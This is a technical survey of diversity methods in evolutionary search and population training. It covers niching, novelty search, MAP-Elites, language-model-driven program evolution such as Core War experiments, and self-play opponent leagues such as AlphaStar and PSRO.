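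| Members | 1 child | 2 children | 3 children | 5 children | 11 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 27.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 82.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.9 |

For populations of four or more, every run succeeded when the number of children was less than half the number of members, rounded down. Five members producing two children don't meet this condition, and only 79.3% of those runs succeeded. Almost every run failed when there were at least as many children as members. An alternative is to score whole populations and keep the group of survivors with the highest total shared fitness. This works with two members, but with 40 members and eight children it means comparing 377 million possible groups.

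### Choosing a radius and a distance

Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of radius the major flaw of fitness sharing, because it requires knowing in advance how far apart the peaks are. A single radius also assumes that the peaks are about evenly spaced. One of their test functions has five peaks between 0 and 1, the tallest at 0.080 and the second tallest, 95% as high, at 0.247. With a radius of 0.2, clearing would set the fitness of every solution on the second peak to zero. A radius that is too small can slow the search. When Covantes Osuna and Sudholt used the smallest radius that still separated two peaks, the population formed many niches between them, and runs that started on one peak took much longer to find the other.

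The right radius also depends on how distance is measured. Oliveto and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same radius of n/2 but defined distance as the number of digits in which two strings differ. No run with five or more members found both tops. Two random strings differ in about n/2 digits, so members hardly shared fitness. Doubling the radius raised the success rate to between 90% and 100% in populations of five or more that produced one child at a time.

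This problem is more severe for large neural networks. If each network has 100,000 independent, normally distributed random weights, the distance between two networks varies by only about 0.2% from pair to pair. Almost any niche radius therefore puts either every network in its own niche or all of them in one. Training changes the weights, but two networks with identical behaviour can still be far apart if their hidden units are ordered differently.

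The usual answer is to measure distance in behaviour, such as foot contact for the walkers. Comparing all 780 pairs in a population of 40 takes almost no compute compared with training them. On TwoMax, the difference in the number of ones works as a distance because the count determines which hill a string is on, but Oliveto and colleagues point out that this uses knowledge of the problem that may not be available. An engineer who measures behaviour still has to choose the features and the radius. One way to set the radius is to measure the distances between repeated measurements of the same walker and between walkers whose gaits clearly differ, then choose a value between the two sets.

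Even a good behavioural distance doesn't solve the problem of the 32 independently trained walkers. Niching affects which members survive and reproduce, but in PBT each agent spends most of its time learning by gradient descent on the original reward. If that training turns every hopper into a strider, niching has no hoppers left to protect. The engineer then has to reward diversity during training or store hoppers outside the population before they change.

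## Quality-diversity algorithms

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms search for many solutions that behave differently and that each perform well compared with others that behave similarly. They save copies of these solutions in an archive, so if training turns the last agent that hops into one that strides, the hopping version is not lost. QD algorithms developed from novelty search, which rewards new behaviour and ignores quality.

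### Rewarding novelty alone

Selecting for fitness can lead a search away from its goal. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot scores higher the further it travels. The first robots all fall over, so the best score goes to whichever falls furthest, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Another robot might swing its legs in a steady rhythm, which a gait needs, but selection discards it if it falls on the spot. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive. They replace the fitness score with a measure of how far a member's behaviour is from what the search has already found:

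ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. With k = 3, a walker at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 0.13, the mean of those distances. A walker at distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has a novelty of 0.7, so selection favours it even if it fell over. The archive limits cycling because returning to an old behaviour gives a low novelty score.

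Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends near the goal. The fitness score measured how close the robot finished to the goal, and the behaviour descriptor was its final position. Every version used NEAT to evolve the neural networks that controlled the robot.

| Selection | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Fitness | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 4 of 40 |
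| Novelty of final position | 39 of 40 |
| Novelty of final position, archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40 |
| Novelty of the fitness score | 11 of 40 |
| Fitness, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty of final position, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |

Fitness-based search did no better than chance because the robots nearest the goal were in dead ends. Novelty search rewarded robots for finishing in new places, one of which was the goal. Removing two outer walls meant that robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering outside, and novelty search lost nearly all its advantage.

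The results also show that a descriptor can be quite crude if it keeps apart the behaviours that lead to different places, which bears on the common objection that someone has to design it by hand. Using the fitness score as the descriptor worked poorly because it treats all positions at the same distance from the goal as one behaviour, so it can fail to distinguish a useful corridor from a dead end. Other changes mattered less. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of one did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares roughly tripled the evaluations needed, from 35,109 to 117,107, but the search still usually succeeded.

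On the two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that travelled 4.04 metres, averaged across 50 runs, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. This is a modest average gain on a difficult task, but the best walker from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from fitness-based search.

### Competing with similar solutions

Novelty search works well when doing something new takes some skill, but badly when novelty is easy. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) showed this failure in simulated creatures whose bodies evolved along with their controllers. The descriptor was a creature's height, mass and number of active joints. Selecting for novelty alone produced many different bodies, but they couldn't move effectively.

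If distance travelled is added as a second objective, a tall, light creature again has to compete with a compact one that naturally moves faster. Local competition instead scores a creature by how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body shape it outperforms. A tall creature that travels three metres, further than 12 of its neighbours, scores 12, while a compact creature that travels 20 metres but beats only five of its neighbours scores 5. The algorithm keeps novelty and this local score as separate objectives, along with a third that protects unusual genomes, and one creature dominates another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

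Lehman and Stanley ran each of four versions 15 times, with 1,000 creatures for 500 generations. Novelty with ordinary, global competition found the creatures that travelled furthest, but its runs usually converged on one body plan. Novelty with local competition made the best use of the different body shapes. One typical run ended with a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and two kinds of four-legged creature. The best performer from local competition was about as good as the best from selecting for fitness alone. It fell short of the best from global competition because local competition spread a fixed population over more designs.

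### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which divides the descriptor space into fixed cells and stores the best solution found in each, called the cell's elite. The algorithm uses no neighbour calculations or separate population.

1. Generate some random solutions, measure their fitness and behaviour, and store the best one in each cell.
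2. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal chances for all, and make an altered copy of its elite.
3. Run the copy to measure its fitness and find out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or its elite has a lower fitness. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

For the walkers, the cells could be the 100 combinations of foot-contact time in tenths. Suppose the best strider scores 9 and the best hopper, in another cell, scores 5. The algorithm alters the hopper and gets a walker that scores 7 and belongs in the hopper's cell. The new walker replaces the hopper despite scoring less than the strider, because it competes only with the walker in its own cell. The algorithm would have discarded it if it had scored 4, or if it had belonged in the strider's cell, because the strider scores 9.

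In PBT, a copy of the strider could replace the same hopper even if the hopper's score rose from 5 to 7. In MAP-Elites, exact copies of the strider all belong in one cell, so they can't displace solutions in other cells, however high they score. Genetic drift also stops among filled cells if scores are exact, because a solution with an equal score doesn't replace the elite.

Selection pressure within a cell is as strong as possible, since only the best solution survives. There is no selection pressure between elites when parents are chosen. With 50 filled cells, the strider and the hopper each have a one in 50 chance of becoming the next parent. But behaviours that occupy many cells get more offspring in total. If 40 of the 50 cells hold slightly different striders, four in five parents will be striders, so an engineer who divides one gait into many cells also directs most of the search to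 that gait. Mouret and Clune tried favouring some cells, such as those next to empty ones, but in preliminary experiments this did no better than giving every filled cell an equal chance.

A quality-diversity archive stores the best solution found for each type of behaviour, regardless of its ancestry. For example, mutating a controller that makes a robot stride may produce one that makes it hop, which then replaces the archive's existing hopping controller if it performs better. When Mouret and Clune traced four randomly chosen elites back to the start of a run, all four descended from the same random solution. Their lineages had passed through much of the archive, so solutions with one type of behaviour had served as steps towards solutions with another. Counting surviving founders would therefore have wrongly suggested that the archive had lost its diversity.

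### Results and the cost of filling cells

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with other methods on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image. The archive sorted networks by connection cost and modularity. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for them than novelty search with local competition, random sampling or an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Its best network also performed better than those of the other methods, including the evolutionary algorithm, which selected only for performance.

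The second test used soft robots built from up to 1,000 small blocks and sorted by body size and share of stiff material into an archive of 128 × 128 cells. MAP-Elites again covered far more designs, but its best robot was not significantly faster than the best from the other methods. The robots in the cells it filled were also further below the best known for those cells than the other methods' robots were. Mouret and Clune attribute this to spreading the same number of evaluations over far more cells. They call all these results preliminary, and only five to eight runs of each method had finished.

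With a fixed number of evaluations, adding more cells leaves fewer attempts to improve each one. A search with 10,000 evaluations and 1,000 filled cells gives each elite about ten offspring. In a test on a real robot arm, where evaluations are slow, Mouret and Clune used only 64 cells and 640 evaluations.

Some of that effort also goes into useless solutions. The first walker to reach an empty cell enters the archive even if it falls over and scores 1, and it is then as likely to become a parent as the best walker. The archive keeps it because it may lead to something better, but many such walkers never do. An engineer can require a minimum fitness for entry, at the risk of excluding some that would have. High-scoring solutions can also be useless. One group of fast soft robots was a single block wide and did well because of a quirk in the simulator. This was easy to notice because the robots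 formed a narrow strip of high scores on the archive's map.

### Extensions of MAP-Elites

A grid becomes unmanageable with many descriptors. If each descriptor is split into ten divisions, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. A Voronoi partition fixes the number of cells. The engineer chooses, say, 1,000 centre points spread across the descriptor space, and each solution belongs to the cell of the nearest centre. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes how a clustering algorithm can place the centres using a reference sample of behaviours. Adding descriptors doesn't add cells, but it makes each cell cover a wider range of behaviours, so a hopper and a limper may have to compete for the same cell.

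Other extensions are designed to make better use of each evaluation. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites with different behaviour often have much in common and lie in a small part of the space of possible weights. Altering an elite partly in the direction of another therefore wastes fewer attempts than altering it in a random direction. When only a few evaluations are practical, an engineer can also train a statistical model to predict scores and use real tests mainly to improve its predictions, as in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), though errors in the model then make the archive less reliable.

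CMA-ME learns which alterations to make by adapting its search distribution. It draws a batch of solutions from a normal distribution, ranks them by how much they improved the archive, and shifts and stretches the distribution towards the most successful. If lengthening the stride and bending the knee work well together, later batches will tend to change both at once. CMA-ME stops giving credit for a cell as soon as the cell holds a good solution, so the search may leave a promising area too early. A later version, CMA-MAE, raises each cell's entry threshold gradually. With a learning rate of 0.1, a solution scoring 7 raises a threshold of 5 only to 5.2. Further solutions scoring between 5.2 and 7 therefore still count as improvements.

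Random changes rarely improve a neural network with many thousands of weights, so PGA-MAP-Elites creates some offspring by policy gradient. It trains a second network, called a critic, on experience from many evaluations to estimate which actions lead to high reward. It then adjusts a copy of an elite's weights to increase the critic's estimate. Random variation produces the other offspring and helps to find new cells. Updating a copy also solves the problem that niching leaves unsolved in PBT. If the gradient turns a copy of the hopper into a strider, the copy competes for a strider's cell, and the original hopper stays in the archive.

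A lucky score can also keep a better solution out of a cell. Besides re-evaluating the final archive, an engineer can have the algorithm periodically remove elites during the search, re-evaluate them and return them to the archive according to their new results, as Guo and colleagues describe. The extra evaluations increase the computation needed for every cell.

### Putting diversity in the training loss

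Diversity via Determinants (DvD), the method that Parker-Holder and colleagues proposed, needs neither cells nor an archive. It trains a small population of M policies on a combined objective:

J = Σ E[Rᵢ] + λ det K, summed over the M policies

The first term is the total expected reward, and K is the population's similarity matrix. Its determinant, det K, falls to zero if two policies behave identically. The gradient therefore moves a policy towards higher reward and away from the others. Because DvD compares policies by their actions, nobody has to choose features such as foot contact.

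Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that if a task has a finite set of states and at least M different optimal policies, some value of λ makes the objective highest only when the population contains M different optimal policies. The proof doesn't give that value, and setting λ too high pushes policies away from good behaviour. DvD therefore switches between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 during training. For each value, it keeps a probability distribution over the chance that using it will raise the reward. It draws a random number from each distribution and uses the value with the higher draw. If λ = 0.5 has raised the reward in six of ten rounds and λ = 0 in three of ten, DvD will usually choose 0.5 but sometimes try 0 again. This rule favours immediate gains, so it could turn diversity off before its benefit appears.

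In one test, a wall stood between an agent and its goal. Heading straight for the goal scores fairly well until the agent hits the wall, while going round the wall scores worse at first. With five policies, DvD got past the wall in all ten runs, but plain evolution strategies and a method that rewards novelty did not. On tasks where two robots could earn reward by running forwards or backwards, three policies were enough to learn both directions.

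DvD's advantage was smaller on a simulated humanoid, which can score 5,000 by standing still because it earns a bonus for every step it stays upright. After a million steps, the median best score over seven runs was 6,091 for DvD, 5,654 for five policies without the diversity term and 5,727 for a single policy. DvD's leads of 6 to 8% were statistically significant, but it usually took longer to run. On four simpler tasks that did not need diversity, DvD did nearly as well as plain evolution strategies, while the novelty method failed to learn.

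DvD concentrates its training on a few policies, which suits tasks where each policy needs a lot of training. MAP-Elites can keep thousands of solutions but trains each one much less. DvD also doesn't store earlier policies, so if its only hopping policy learns to stride instead, the hopping behaviour is lost. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the two approaches by keeping an archive and training for reward and for diversity in separate phases. Policies that become different but worse then don't replace better ones.

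### When language models write the variants

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. Language models can make sensible changes instead, which has made evolutionary search practical for much longer programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the loop that such systems share: choose one or more earlier programs, prompt a language model to modify or combine them, run the result and record its score. This loop can run without changing the model's weights.

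FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divides its programs among islands. It prompts a language model with earlier programs from one island to generate a better one. Every few hours, FunSearch clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This removes stuck islands, but it also spreads high-scoring programs across the population. With ten islands whose ranking never changed, about four resets would fill every island with descendants of a single original island.

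AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can change whole programs rather than one short function, and combines islands with an archive based on MAP-Elites. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) and many other projects use OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) explains that each OpenEvolve island has its own archive, which sorts programs into cells by their length and by how much their code differs from that of other programs. The model receives a parent program and three to five others from the archive, and proposes an edit. The new program enters the archive if it passes the tests and beats the program in its cell.

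These descriptors are easy to compute for any program, but longer variable names alone could put a program in a new cell. Cells can also take many attempts to fill. In one run with 12 islands and 1,500 attempts, only about 12% of the edits entered an archive, or about 15 per island.

*RankEvolve* (2026), which uses similar descriptors to search for document-retrieval algorithms, gives the usual reason for keeping an archive, which is that always modifying the best program would soon stall the search. Many systems nonetheless restore some of the selection pressure that MAP-Elites removed. According to *AdaEvolve* (2026), OpenEvolve by default chooses 70% of parents to exploit what already works and 30% to explore. The islands in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) are even less isolated, because the persistent agent running each one can read every program in the archive, including those from other islands.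 A successful idea can therefore spread without any program migrating.

### One model's habits

An archive can keep only what the language model writes. Suppose a model uses a particular strategy in one of every 10,000 programs. The chance that the strategy appears at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. Dividing the attempts among four islands that use the same model doesn't change this. If one island uses a different model that writes the strategy 1% of the time, its 250 attempts have a 92% chance of producing it. In practice, the parent program also affects what a model writes, so a good archive can make rare strategies more likely, but it can't remove the model's bias toward some strategies.

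Engineers can try to get more variety from one model. *TurboEvolve* (2026) prompts a model for several different candidates per call instead of one. Guo and colleagues keep a model's 70 billion weights fixed and evolve its prompt, which they represent as about 32,000 numbers. Small changes to these numbers steer the model towards different kinds of answer. On programming and creative-writing tasks, Guo and colleagues report 46% higher coverage than an earlier QD method that also used a language model to write and judge text.

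### Core War: convergence within one model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studies diversity in Core War, a game in which short programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Its method, also called Digital Red Queen, runs MAP-Elites in rounds. In each round, a language model writes and modifies warriors, and the archive sorts them by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use. The best warrior becomes the champion and joins the opponents for later rounds. Changing the opponents makes old scores invalid, so each round starts a new archive, which in the main experiment contained the earlier champions.

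These descriptors measure what a warrior does when it runs, so renaming a variable can't create a new behaviour. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the archive mattered by putting all warriors in a single cell, which left only the best one as a parent. Performance was significantly worse, especially in later rounds. This is direct evidence that the archive improved the search, though only in one game, where small changes in code can have large effects.

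A single round of training produced specialists. When Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-designed opponents, the warriors collectively could defeat or tie 96.3% of those opponents, but the average warrior could defeat or tie only 27.9%. Training over several rounds produced warriors that did better against opponents they had never faced. Training against all earlier champions instead of only the latest one also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

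The archive did not keep the results of separate runs from converging. Kumar and colleagues ran DRQ from 96 different starting warriors and recorded how each champion scored against 317 human-designed ones. Over successive rounds, these scores became more alike across runs, but the champions' source code did not. The convergence was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs.

Some of this convergence may reflect improvement. Two warriors that beat nearly everyone will have similar scores against most opponents, even if one wins by copying itself and the other by overwriting its opponents' code. All 96 runs also used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which may have favoured similar strategies. An archive preserves different behaviours within a round, but taking only the highest scorer from each round still selects for whatever works best generally. Anyone who needs a varied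 set of opponents or test cases should keep the whole archive, not just the champions.

### DEI: mixing models

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) extended DRQ to four islands, each with its own language model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each round, every island sends its champion to the others, which add it to their opponents and, if it belongs in an empty cell, to their archives. For comparison, Donaghy and Rastogi also ran four islands that all used the same model, and a single island. Each version made about 250 model calls per round in total.

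| Version | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One island | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four islands, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four islands, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the calls among different models increased coverage, but splitting them among four copies of one model did not. With different models, 42% to 48% of the champions that an island received belonged in cells it had not filled, compared with 9% to 35% when all four islands used the same model.

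The QD-scores are harder to interpret. In a Core War battle with N warriors, the survivors share N points, so the highest possible score rises with the number of opponents. Islands that exchange champions have more opponents than an island alone. Donaghy and Rastogi don't describe scoring the final archives against a common set of opponents, so some of the gain over the single island may come from this difference. It would not explain the gap between the two four-island versions, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of that gap. A caption gives the higher final score to the islands with the same model, which contradicts the table of results.

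For each of the four models, the mixed version also had the highest average success rate against unfamiliar human-designed warriors, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate was 85% in the mixed version, 82.5% with four copies and 77.5% alone, with standard deviations of 9, 11 and 4 points. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind these averages. Donaghy and Rastogi work for Gensyn, which developed the network software that connects the islands. The coverage result is a good reason to try mixing models, but it needs repeating on other tasks.

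### Searches that do without an archive

Some problems don't need an archive of programs. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that uses a language model to improve the current best program, with no database or islands. The script broke ten records for fitting circles into a given space, for $28. Its starting program already tried many random arrangements of circles, so the search had a source of variety even though it kept only one program.

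*AdaEvolve* also tests different numbers of islands. On a circle-packing task, two islands scored higher on average than five (2.619 against 2.589). On a signal-processing task, five scored higher (0.609 against 0.551), though the results with five varied widely. When progress stalls, *AdaEvolve* has a language model write suggestions for new approaches. Removing these suggestions lowered scores more than any other change on both tasks, so generating new ideas may matter more than how a system stores old ones.

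Before committing to a large archive, an engineer can repeat the single-cell test from Core War with the same model and number of evaluations. If the best solution from the single-cell run is equally good, the large archive is worthwhile only for someone who will use its other solutions.

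## Keeping a range of opponents in competitive self-play

In competitive training, as in Core War, the choice of opponents determines which skills selection rewards. If the range of opponents is too narrow, an agent can win every training match without getting any better.

### Cycling and convergence to one style

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent trains until it beats its latest version, and the winner becomes the next opponent. This can lead to strategic cycling, where the agent returns to strategies it has already beaten. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, version 1 might always play rock, after which version 2 learns paper, version 3 learns scissors, and version 4 goes back to rock. Every version beats the one before it, so these matches are an unbroken run of wins, but version 4 plays exactly like version 1 and loses to version 2.

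Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each agent v has a rating f(v) and the payoff of v against w is f(v) − f(w). Cycling can't happen in such a game, because if each version beats the last, the newest has a higher rating than all the earlier ones. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents. Self-play suits games in which ratings predict results well.

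Cycling can also keep an agent from finding a better strategy. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, which beats each of the others by a small margin. The table gives the payoff to the strategy in each row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
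| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| X | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

When rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, X, that never loses, self-play that starts from rock never finds it. Paper earns 1 against rock and X earns only 0.4, so self-play switches to paper. For the same reason, it then chooses scissors over X, and then returns to rock.

Self-play can also fail by converging to one style, as when every wrestler charges. An engineer can distinguish this from cycling by playing the current agent against its saved versions. A cycling agent loses to some of them, while a converged agent usually ties or beats them all and shows its weakness only against an opponent with another style. Training against saved versions helps with cycling because they include strategies that the agent has forgotten how to beat. It doesn't fix convergence if the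 saved versions all charge too, because the agent never practises against a wrestler that sidesteps.

### Playing against past versions

Fictitious self-play trains each new version to do as well as possible against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In the game with X, version 1 plays rock and version 2 plays paper. Version 3 faces half rock and half paper. Against that mixture, paper earns 0.5, X earns 0.4 and scissors earns 0, so version 3 also plays paper. Version 4 faces one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors now earn 0.33 each and X still earns 0.4, so version 4 plays X.

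Without X there is no single winner, and new versions keep switching between rock, paper and scissors. But the mixture of all versions approaches one-third of each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. In two-player zero-sum games, theory guarantees that the mixture converges to an equilibrium, but not that the latest version does. An engineer who keeps only the final network may therefore lose the mixture's robustness.

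Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, reduce self-play methods to two choices: which versions of an agent to store and which of them to play against. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, favouring those from which it still had most to learn. Hernandez and colleagues still found policies changing in cycles when they compared several self-play methods in a simple environment. Playing against past opponents can nevertheless reduce cycling considerably, as it did in Core War.

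### Prioritising opponents that still win

As training goes on, an equal mixture wastes more and more games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritised fictitious self-play for AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to

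(1 − x)^p

where a higher p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent has 100 past opponents, beats 99 of them 95% of the time and beats the last only 10% of the time. An equal mixture would give that last opponent 1% of the games, and the agent could ignore it with almost no effect on its average score. With p = 1 it gets 15% of the games, and with p = 2 it gets 77%.

Under this rule, a weak agent can spend most of its time losing to much stronger opponents. Vinyals and colleagues therefore also use the weight x(1 − x), which is largest for opponents that the agent beats half the time.

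### The AlphaStar league

Prioritising opponents works only if the pool contains one that can beat the agent. AlphaStar's league trained extra agents, called exploiters, to supply such opponents. The full league trained 12 agents at once and regularly added frozen copies of them to the pool.

- **Main agents** are the ones meant for use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players, prioritised by difficulty. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and past main agents that they could no longer beat.
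- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. If one almost always lost, it practised against earlier versions of them. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, it joined the pool as a frozen copy and started again from a network trained on human games.
- **League exploiters** play against all past players, looking for a strategy that nobody in the league can beat. After joining the pool, they had a 25% chance of starting again from the human-trained network.

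An exploiter can be useful without being good in general. Even if it wins through one surprise attack and collapses when that attack fails, the main agents have to learn to survive the attack. Restarting the exploiters gives them a chance to find a different one.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the choice of opponents in a smaller set-up with one map, one of StarCraft's three races and no exploiters. The table gives each agent's Elo rating (a measure of strength based on match results) and its lowest win rate against any past version of itself, averaged over training.

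| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 1,519 | 46% |
| Equal mixture of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 47% of games against the top agent. Its rating did not reflect how much it had forgotten. Playing only past versions prevented most of the forgetting but produced much weaker agents in the same number of steps. Combining the two produced strong agents with less forgetting.

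Adding exploiters helped further. The last column shows relative population performance, which measures how well a whole league does when each side can choose its best mixture of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. Exploiters are extra agents to train, so the larger leagues probably used more computation, which may account for some of the gain.

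Human data mattered even more. Every agent began by imitating human games, paid a penalty for departing too far from human play, and at times earned a reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game. Without the sampled strategies, the rating in the smaller set-up fell from 1,540 to 1,400. Without the penalty as well, it fell to 1,020, and with no human data it was 149. Much of the league's variety therefore came from human games, and the exploiters extended it.

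After 44 days of training, the full AlphaStar system ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. Its main agents also improved during training against test agents that followed particular human strategies. Those test agents had no part in the training, so this improvement is better evidence of robustness than wins inside the league. The matches against people did not test whether an opponent could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with explicit goals are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were, so the original league probably missed some.

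### A league that converged anyway

A league can have all three kinds of agent and still lose its variety. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built a close copy of AlphaStar's league with far less computation, generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learning from them at 1/30 of its speed. The agents kept improving, but in several repetitions the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, a zergling rush or a roach push, and the whole league produced only a few types of unit. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. An exploiter can find a weakness only if its own training reaches a strategy that exposes it, and with so few games most exploiters never reached one.

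Their main remedy was to begin with more variety. They divided human games by strategy or type of unit and trained a separate starting network on each part. Some new exploiters then started from these specialists, while others continued training from past exploiters. The resulting league used a much wider range of units and strategies.

The final agent trained for 57 days on 144 graphics processors. It beat two players of Master rank 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. These results don't isolate the effect of diversity, because Han and colleagues also gave the main agent hand-written rules about the game and used a different learning algorithm for the last 15 days. The earlier convergence is more informative for someone with a small budget, because it shows that copying a league's structure doesn't remove the need to check which strategies its exploiters use.

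### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) compute the mixture of opponents from a table of results instead of fixing it in advance. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the training loop.

1. **Measure.** Play every policy in the population against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. **Solve.** Treat the table as a game in which each player chooses a policy, and find its Nash equilibrium.
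3. **Respond.** Train a new policy to score as highly as possible against that mixture.
4. **Expand.** Add the new policy to the population and return to step 1.

Suppose the population in the game with X already holds rock, paper and scissors. Its payoff matrix is the top left part of the earlier table:

A = [0, −1, 1; 1, 0, −1; −1, 1, 0]

The equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors one-third of the time each. Against this mixture, rock earns (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0, and so do paper and scissors, while X earns 0.4. PSRO therefore adds X. In the new table X beats everything else, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on X. No strategy can earn more than 0 against X, so the search stops.

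Other methods differ in the second step. Plain self-play puts all the weight on the newest policy, while fictitious self-play weights every policy equally. PSRO has the advantage that twenty near-copies of rock don't make rock twenty times as important. But with 100 policies and 1,000 games per pair, adding one more policy takes 100,000 games just to fill in the table. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by learning the opponents' mixture while the new policy trains, and report similar results in a fiftieth of the time on two small poker games. Another drawback of PSRO is that the third step is a full reinforcement-learning run, which may fail to find the equivalent of X even when it exists.

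A population can also reach the equilibrium without learning the whole game. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if a game had a move that always forced a tie, its equilibrium would be trivial to find, and a population could stop there without learning to exploit a weak opponent. Their variant, rectified PSRO, trains each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against those it beats or ties. They argue that training rock against paper, which beats it, would make rock more like scissors, reducing variety.

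In Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide ten coins among three areas, rectified PSRO outperformed ordinary PSRO, fictitious self-play and plain self-play. But a population of every version that plain self-play had produced did slightly better than the populations from ordinary PSRO and fictitious self-play. Keeping past versions is therefore worth trying before building anything more elaborate.

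Rectified PSRO fails on the game with X. In a population of rock, paper and scissors, rock trains against equal shares of rock and scissors. Staying with rock earns 0.5 and switching to X earns 0.4, so rock doesn't switch. Paper and scissors don't switch either, for the same reason. AlphaStar used exploiters to help overcome weaknesses, which Perez Nieves and colleagues say turned out to matter more in StarCraft than building on strengths.

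### Diversity measured by results

The payoff table also gives a way to measure diversity without a list of features such as foot contact. Each policy's row records how it does against every opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues define a population's gamescape as the set of all weighted averages of these rows, which is the range of outcomes the population can produce by mixing its members.

A wrestler that charges with its left arm raised adds nothing to the population if it wins and loses against the same opponents, by the same margins, as an existing charger, even if it looks different on video. Its row in the payoff matrix duplicates the existing charger's, so the gamescape stays the same, and it poses no new problem as an opponent. A policy that plays rock half the time and scissors half the time also adds nothing if the population already includes pure rock and pure scissors, because its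 row is the average of theirs.

A judgement that two agents are duplicates holds only for the opponents in the table. If rock is the only opponent so far, paper and X both win, and the table doesn't show that they will fare differently against scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a policy that seems to be beaten outright may belong to a cycle whose other members haven't appeared yet. Before discarding an apparent duplicate, an engineer can test it against a few newly trained opponents. Payoffs also record only the result, so this measure is a poor choice for someone who cares how an agent wins.

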